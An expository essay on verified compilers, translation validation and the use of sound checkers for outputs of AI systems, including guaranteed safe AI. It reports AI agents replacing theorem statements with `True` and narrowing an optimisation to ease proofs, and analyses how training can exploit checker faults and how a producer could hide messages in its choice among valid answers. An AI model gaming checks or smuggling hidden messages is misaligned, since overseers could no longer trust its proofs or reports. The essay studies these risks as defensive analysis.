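CompCert compiles most of the C language for several kinds of processor. It translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, and its developers directly proved most of the passes between them correct for every input program. The proofs combine into one theorem that any assembly code CompCert produces refines the C program.

The main exception is register allocation. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, and the compiler must decide which variables to keep in them at each point. Good allocators use elaborate heuristics to find an efficient assignment. Checking an assignment is simpler, because the validator only has to confirm that every instruction still reads the right value. For example, it must reject an assignment if two variables share a register while the program still needs both values. Hasp Project's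 *Progress in Formal Verification of Compilers* (2024) explains that a validator was chosen because proving one correct is much easier than proving the allocator against a precise specification.

CompCert's parser, which works out the grammatical structure of the source text, follows a similar plan. An untrusted program generates the parser from a grammar, and a verified validator checks that the two match. This check happens when developers build the compiler, so it covers every later run.

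Calling untrusted code from a verified program requires care. Coq treats the register allocator as a mathematical function, which always returns the same result for the same input. But the real allocator is an OCaml program with a few variables that keep their values between calls. Monniaux and Boulmé illustrate the danger with a function that returns 1 on its first call, 2 on its second and so on. Coq can prove that two calls give equal results, yet the results differ when the program runs. Monniaux and Boulmé consider this unlikely to affect CompCert, because CompCert would have to run the allocator twice on the same input and rely on the results being equal. CompCert-KVX avoids the assumption for some of its untrusted functions by modelling them as functions that may return different results on each call.

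Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) lists three things that users must trust despite the proof: the definitions of the source and target languages, the tools that turn the Coq code into a running program, and Coq itself. This list covers only the verified part of the compiler. Users of the whole compiler also rely on unverified code that prepares the C text and prints the assembly code, and on a separate assembler and linker.

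### Testing compilers with random programs

The best-known evidence on where compilers fail comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues' *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one permitted result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the results. If one compiler's executable gave a different result from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

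Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Many of the bugs in GCC and LLVM were in the *middle end*, the part that optimises the intermediate code. Some appeared even with optimisation turned off.

In CompCert they found six errors of the following kind:

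```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1, but CompCert 1.6 produced code that returned 0. All six errors were in the unverified front end, and Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover more of it. In two further bugs, CompCert put a value into an instruction field that was too small to hold it, because the formal description of the processor omitted the limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

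Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with Csmith, which generates random C programs, and found no middle-end bugs. They tested a later development version for about six years of processor time and never saw it miscompile a program. This strongly suggests that the proofs worked, since the same tests had found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tried. It is weaker evidence about features that Csmith didn't generate, such as floating-point numbers, recursion and function pointers.

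The bug counts for GCC and LLVM are out of date. The compilers' developers fixed most of the reported bugs, and even by version 2.8, the rate at which LLVM produced wrong code in a test of a million random programs had fallen to 0.0002%. But other methods have kept finding errors. By July 2025, the developers of Alive2 and arm-tv, the two validators for LLVM, had reported a total of 92 new bugs.

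Yang and colleagues also never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, although Knight and Leveson's experiment had found that independently written programs often fail together. Yang and colleagues suggest that compilers differ from those programs because most compiler bugs are in passes that work on intermediate code, and each compiler has its own intermediate language.

Later faults in CompCert fit the pattern of 2011. Monniaux and Boulmé describe several in the code that turns CompCert's final data structure into assembly text:

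- CompCert printed some rarely used multiply-and-add instructions with their operands in the wrong order.
- A built-in operation for copying memory contained a wrong test for whether two registers were the same. On four kinds of processor this could produce wrong code without any warning.
- The formal descriptions of some operations omitted registers that those operations overwrite.

Omitting the registers apparently did no harm, because CompCert didn't keep lasting values in them. But somebody could have added an optimisation that kept values there, proved it correct from the faulty description, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code despite a complete proof.

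Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination*, likewise expect further bugs at this end of the compiler rather than in Coq or OCaml. Validation can cover part of the gap. For some processors, AbsInt, which sells CompCert, also offers Valex, a tool that compares the final machine code with CompCert's assembly code.

### A verified kernel compiled with GCC

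The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, had proved in Isabelle/HOL that about 9,500 lines of C met their specification, but the processor runs the machine code that GCC generated from that C. They tried CompCert but found the result unsatisfactory, because CompCert's definition of C, written in Coq, might differ from the one in their Isabelle proofs, especially where a kernel deliberately breaks the rules of C.

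Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, instead checked the binary file that GCC 4.5.1 and the linker had produced. They started from both ends:

1. They took the meaning of the C code from the existing Isabelle proofs.
2. A decompiler in the proof assistant HOL4 translated the machine code into mathematical functions and proved each translation correct against a detailed model of the ARM processor.
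3. They expressed both versions as graphs in a common language.
4. A search program looked for a way to match the graphs, including their loops, and two SMT solvers checked that the binary refined the C code.

They ran the check on code from two of GCC's optimisation levels, of which the second optimises more:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
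| No proof found | 0 | 18 |
| Check abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Twenty-one of the functions abandoned at level 1 control the hardware directly, and the original seL4 proof hadn't covered them either. Most of the 18 failures at level 2 involved loops that GCC had restructured, and they don't indicate wrong code. Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs. Using only the level with complete results would slow seL4 by 15% to 20%, depending on the operation.

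The check removed GCC, the linker and the program that reads C into Isabelle from the trusted base. GCC no longer had to follow the C standard, as long as this binary did what the proofs about the C code assumed. One function in the kernel fills memory in a way that violates C's type rules, so the C standard allowed GCC to compile it into something unwanted, but the successful check is evidence that GCC didn't.

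Users had to trust the ARM model, the matching tools and the SMT solvers instead of these programs. Hasp Project notes that the conversion to graphs was unverified. The researchers were also bothered by the reliance on solvers, and *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work on repeating the result inside Isabelle.

### What each approach costs

A verified compiler is proved correct for every program in advance, whereas seL4's check covers one binary and must be rerun for each new version of the kernel or compiler. However, the check also covers the linker and optimisations that nobody has tried to prove correct. In *Translation validation for verified, efficient and timely operating systems*, Sewell sees an advantage in having one method that handles many complex transformations without separate treatment for each. But every time the seL4 researchers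 changed GCC versions, they had to adjust how their tools recognised the compiler's use of the stack, the memory area for local variables.

Until recently, nobody had measured how much more work it takes to prove an optimisation correct than to check its output. Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, had the coding agent Claude Code write two versions of each of three optimisations for a compiler of a simple Fortran-like language. In the first version, the optimisation produced a certificate for a verified checker. In the second, the agent proved the optimisation correct in Lean.

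| Optimisation | Agent's working time, checked | Agent's working time, proved | Lines added to proofs, proved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 18 minutes | 5 hours 58 minutes | 4,348 |
| Also removing unused assignments | 1 hour 5 minutes | 8 hours 11 minutes | 8,158 |
| Replacing variables with known constants | 1 hour 10 minutes | 9 hours 40 minutes | 6,131 |

The checked versions needed no proofs of their own, but the checker needed a soundness proof. The checker had wrongly rejected some correct certificates, for example for an instruction that jumps to itself, and each fix required updating that proof. With this work included, the proved versions took about four times as much effort as the checked ones, rather than roughly ten times. Rinard expects a larger gap for harder optimisations.

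Having to write proofs also affected the design. The agent repeatedly tried to simplify its task by narrowing the optimisation, at one point handling only three of nine kinds of assignment. It also chose slow algorithms because they were easier to reason about. When Rinard had it switch to faster ones, it had to revise the proofs. With certificates, the agent could usually change an algorithm immediately.

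Neither approach was always faster to run. Replacing constants in a small program took the checked version about three times as long as the proved one, because checking the certificate took up most of the time. On the largest program, the proved version took almost ten times as long as the checked one because its algorithm was slow. Rinard recommends proving simple optimisations and checking complex ones, which is roughly how CompCert's developers divided the work. The experiment covered only three simple optimisations, one agent and one supervisor.

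AI agents are also reducing the human effort that large proofs require. The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the core of the current version, about 149,000 lines, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, with one expert directing many agents. They kept CompCert's unverified register allocator and verified validator. Their first review found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had replaced with `True`, which Lean accepts because `True` is trivial to prove. The final version proves all 4,908 required statements.

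Wang and colleagues then gave the AI model GPT-6-astra 24 hours to improve the Lean compiler without losing its correctness theorem. On 29 programs, code from the improved compiler ran in 11.7% less time than code from the original CompCert. When the same model worked on the Rocq version, the reduction was 2.3%. This comparison is weak evidence about Lean and Rocq themselves, because the model made only one attempt with each and the two compilers differed at the start. But the results do show that an agent can keep changing a proved compiler and repairing its proofs, which weakens one of the main arguments for checking each compiler output instead.

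The approaches still differ in who is affected when something goes wrong. A wrong step in a compiler's correctness proof stops the developers before they release the compiler, while a validator can reject a translation when a user is compiling a program. If the validator rejects an optimisation, the compiler can discard it and continue with the slower code, as Rinard's does. A compiler can't skip register allocation, so a rejection there leaves the user without a compiled program. The seL4 researchers dealt with such cases by rewriting small parts of the kernel, for example changing the types of some variables so that the compiler could lay them out in memory in only one way.

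Users of a verified compiler have to stay within the limits of its proof. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes nuclear plant control software that uses CompCert to compile automatically generated C code. The software's developers strictly avoid the language extensions that CompCert accepts but its proof doesn't cover.

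## What carries over when the producer is an AI system

A checker's soundness theorem holds regardless of what produced the answer. A neural network that nobody understands can therefore replace a SAT solver or a compiler without weakening the guarantee for an accepted answer.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state this in a very general form. Their checker V may make random choices and question the producer over several rounds, as in the test for graph isomorphism. V is sound with error s if

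for every producer P, every input x and every wrong answer y: V accepts y from P with probability at most s

"Every producer" includes one that has unlimited computing power and has read V's code. For the gcd checker, s is 0, and for 20 rounds of Freivalds's test, it is 2⁻²⁰. A more capable model may find more right answers that pass, but it can't raise a wrong answer's chance of passing above s. Freer and Subramanian (2026) conclude in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that the search for a proof may be arbitrarily complex and unreliable as long as a small kernel checks the result.

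### AI systems that already work this way

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* describes Trivet, a validator in which a language model writes the proofs. An ordinary program first generates a Lean theorem stating that the target function refines the source function, along with a proof outline that settles the routine cases and leaves gaps for the model to fill. Meanwhile, the model looks for a counterexample in case the theorem is false. For example, if a compiler replaced signed division by 2 with a shift, the model might suggest the 8-bit number −1, and the ordinary program would turn this into a proof that the replacement is wrong.

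Trivet accepts a completed proof only if it passes Lean's kernel, contains no placeholders such as `sorry`, uses only the standard axioms, and leaves the theorem and both functions unchanged. In a test on 148 transformations, it proved all 74 valid ones, including ten that Alive2 had failed to settle in time, and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. The last one stayed undecided, so the language model's failure left the user without a verdict but didn't produce a wrong one. Users still have to trust the program that writes the theorem and its Lean description of LLVM's instructions.

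Language models can also propose the optimisations themselves. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) cites LPO, a system that uses language models to find optimisations LLVM has missed, each affecting a few neighbouring instructions. A validator such as Alive2 can check each proposal, and would reject the faulty shift whether a programmer or a language model had suggested it.

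AI provers have begun to work on production code too. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, report on Plonky3, a Rust library for cryptographic proofs. Software translates the Rust code into Lean, people write the theorems, and people or AI provers write the proofs. One function calculates how much a round of a protocol shrinks its data. It returns the smallest of up to three numbers: a fixed maximum, the distance to the final size and, if there is another input to come, the distance to that input's size. In February 2026 the AI prover Aleph proved two theorems giving upper limits on the result, but four other theorems about the function were still unproved in May.

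Klaus and colleagues found that AI provers handled case distinctions and simple arithmetic well. People still had to choose the specifications and find loop invariants, the facts that stay true in every round of a loop. Lean's kernel checks only the Lean version of the code. The translation software couldn't handle one of Plonky3's general functions, so the researchers rewrote the function's core for 64-bit numbers. They consider the rewrite equivalent to the original, but the proof covers only the rewrite.

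### Accidental and optimised errors

Most of the older methods were built for producers that go wrong by accident. A faulty SAT solver doesn't search for proofs that exploit a bug in the checker, but training a model against a checker can have the same effect as searching for them, because it rewards whatever the checker accepts.

Amit and colleagues call one such method reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. The model produces an answer with a proof, and the checker tests them. Training makes that output more likely if the checker accepts it and changes nothing otherwise. Variants of this method, usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, have since become widespread.

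Suppose that on a hard task, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of yielding a right answer with a valid proof, and a 1% chance of yielding a wrong answer that gets past a faulty checker. The checker rejects everything else. If training leaves the model producing only outputs of the accepted kinds, in the same proportions, the share of wrong answers is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 91%

and the checker accepts every one of them. An ordinary program with the same fault would continue to produce such answers 1% of the time. With a sound checker, no wrong answer would ever earn a reward, and the same training would leave only right ones.

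Soundness proofs therefore carry over fully to AI producers, but a checker's good track record does not. The gcd checker that does not test for negative numbers might cause no trouble for years, because ordinary programs rarely return −21. A model that returned it once in training would get the same reward as for 21. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture shows that people using AI can find far more obscure faults, although by December 2026 Breitner had seen no AI agent exploit one unprompted. Freer and Subramanian recommend the tool comparator partly as a defence against AI-generated code that is optimised to compile rather than to be correct.

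Randomised checks are less reliable if they reuse the same random choices while a model is being trained. Suppose someone trains a model to multiply 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of zeros and ones, and uses the same 20 vectors for Freivalds's test every time. For each row of the product, at least 2⁹⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers then pass. Only one of them is right, and training could steer the model towards any of the others. Using fresh random vectors for each answer restores the usual error bound, as long as the model can't predict them.

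### Who writes the specification

A programmer gives a compiler its source program, and a user gives a SAT solver its formula. But an AI system may write the program, the theorem about it and the proof. It can then succeed by choosing an easy theorem, as the agents that moved CompCert to Lean did when they replaced theorem statements with `True`.

Weak specifications can be much harder to spot than that. Aleph's two theorems show that the Plonky3 function's result never exceeds the fixed maximum or the distance to the final size. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both, and so would one that always stopped with an error, because the theorems cover only successful runs. The theorem about the final size also doesn't cover the case where another input is to come. People had written the statements as part of a larger set, so these gaps are not a fault in Aleph's work. But if an AI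 system had offered the two theorems as the complete specification, the kernel would still have accepted them.

The simplest protection is for somebody else to settle the specification before the AI system starts. AI can still help with the drafting. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests using it to criticise specifications and to find cases where two candidates disagree. Suppose one candidate for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, while another also requires it to contain the same elements as the input. Given the input 3, 1, 2, the output 1, 2, 4 would satisfy only the first. A person can judge this example more easily than they can compare two formulas, though the method won't reveal a requirement that both candidates lack.

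### Tasks with no formal specification

Much of what people ask of AI systems has no formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the example of requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

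Developers can check something measurable instead, such as whether a reply contains dangerous instructions from a known list. However, a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conversations may stop doing so once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Another option is to let a person or a second model judge the answers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies trained verifiers, whereas Amit and colleagues write theirs by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that research on verifying model outputs often assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. A judge's approval is the same kind of evidence that testing provides, unless somebody proves that the judge never accepts a wrong answer or bounds how often it does. Training a model to win the judge's approval makes that evidence weaker.

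### What an accepted answer leaves open

Even a perfect specification may allow several answers. A ring of five vertices has five maximum matchings, each leaving out a different vertex. The same witness, the label 2 on every vertex, proves that all five are as large as possible, so the checker accepts any of them. If the vertices are people who need partners, the producer decides who goes without one, and the check doesn't show why it chose that person.

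A producer could use this freedom to favour somebody or hide a message. A network of 100 separate rings has 5¹⁰⁰ maximum matchings, or about 2²³², so the choice among them can carry 232 bits, enough for 29 characters of ordinary text.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes a remedy in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She would require the AI system to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system then has at most one bit of choice, because it can only give the answer or decline. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, she suggests limiting how much information the system's choice of answer can carry.

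Requiring the alphabetically first maximum matching, a–b and c–d, would make the answer for the ring unique. The producer then couldn't choose who is left out, though the rule would always leave out e. The limit applies to each question separately, so a system that can decline at will could spell out the 232-digit message over 232 questions.

Witnesses leave the producer room for choice too. The gcd of 1071 and 462 is unique, but for any whole number k, the coefficients −3 + 22k and 7 − 51k prove it. A producer could hide a message in its choice of k, and a user who shares the coefficients may pass that message on. It is safer to discard them after the check.

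Checking limits which answers get through, but it doesn't establish what the producer is trying to achieve. If users see only answers that passed a sound checker, all of those answers are right, whatever the producer is like. A perfect record of accepted answers is therefore evidence only about the checker, and an investigator would learn more about the producer from the rejected answers. The check also doesn't cover which files an AI agent opens while working on a proof, or what the same model does when asked for something no program can check.

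### Models trained to prove their answers

A model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong on a given question. Amit and colleagues therefore train models to supply a proof with every answer. They call a model *β-self-proving* if the checker accepts its answer with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution. If the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model's answers are right with probability at least β − s. The bound s holds for every input, whereas β is an average over the distribution.

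They tried this on the gcd of numbers up to 10,000, with the two coefficients as the proof. Their model was a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, with 6.3 million parameters. They tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training material | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
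| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and some steps of Euclid's algorithm | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After training on answers and proofs alone, the model gave a right answer without a valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs. The checker rejects these, so users lose many right answers in return for certainty about the ones it accepts. Adding steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples helped most. Models trained this way also proved some results that need more steps than the examples showed, which suggests they had learned more than how to carry out those steps.

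Reinforcement learning took four million rounds, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. It also has to start with a model that already produces some acceptable proofs, because the model learns nothing from rejected ones.

Euclid's algorithm solves this task perfectly, so the experiment shows only that such training can work. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that each new task needs its own model and propose training one model to satisfy many verifiers. Models that write Lean proofs partly achieve this, since one kernel can check theorems from many fields.

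### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend checking from answers to actions in the physical world. The specification of a gcd relates an output to an input. A safety specification for a power grid has to concern what happens after the AI system acts, so the checker also needs a description of how the grid will respond. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
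- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The approach is "agnostic" about how developers built the AI system, so it works even if the system remains impossible to interpret. Even proofs too long for people to read are acceptable, because a small program can check them, as the de Bruijn criterion requires.

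The new element in the trusted base is the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of what errors in it cost. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, this is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

Ammann's reply to critics describes ways to cope with such errors. Developers can verify that a system is safe for a short period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless a new check succeeds. They can also combine a powerful AI controller with a simple backup that they trust. Before each step, the verifier checks only whether the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it couldn't, the backup takes over. A monitor can also trigger the switch when measurements differ from the world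 model's predictions.

### Objections and replies

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. This is a serious objection to proofs about neural networks, but not to checking their outputs. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies in the comments on Ammann's post that "gatekeepers" would stand between an AI system and its surroundings and let an output through only if it came with a valid proof.

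Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to examine, but they may still be false, and the word "guaranteed" can make people forget that.

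The two sides have argued about this mainly using the example of DNA synthesis machines. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed that such machines should require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take "a thousand years of progress" in microbiology. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that it would require simulating entire human bodies, but a reader called this argument a straw man. Omohundro says the machine would only compare each sequence with a list that a biosafety board had approved. A program can easily check this, but the board must then make the difficult judgement about biology, much as Hatfield-Dodds's objection implies.

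Ammann suggests a more ambitious check that would block a virus unless someone could show that none of its proteins helps it enter a human cell. Like other incomplete checkers, it would reject some harmless or useful sequences, including certain gene therapies. Ammann concedes that such a check is beyond current capabilities.

In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the whole programme "vaporware" and complains that its advocates point to narrow, well-understood domains to show that it is feasible, but to the dangers of general AI to show that it is needed. Another commenter replies that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way. Ammann accepts much of the complaint about scope. The approach doesn't suit chatbots or try to change an AI system's goals, but Ammann considers it promising for power grids, supply chains and computer security, where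 failures could do great damage.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (June 2025) judged that these techniques could not yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. AI systems have now written machine-checked proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem, which largely answers critics' doubts that AI would make formal proofs easy to produce soon enough to help. There has been no comparable breakthrough in specifications and world models. In Klaus and colleagues' work on Plonky3, people still had to decide what to prove, and a function that compares a few whole numbers is far easier to describe than a power grid.
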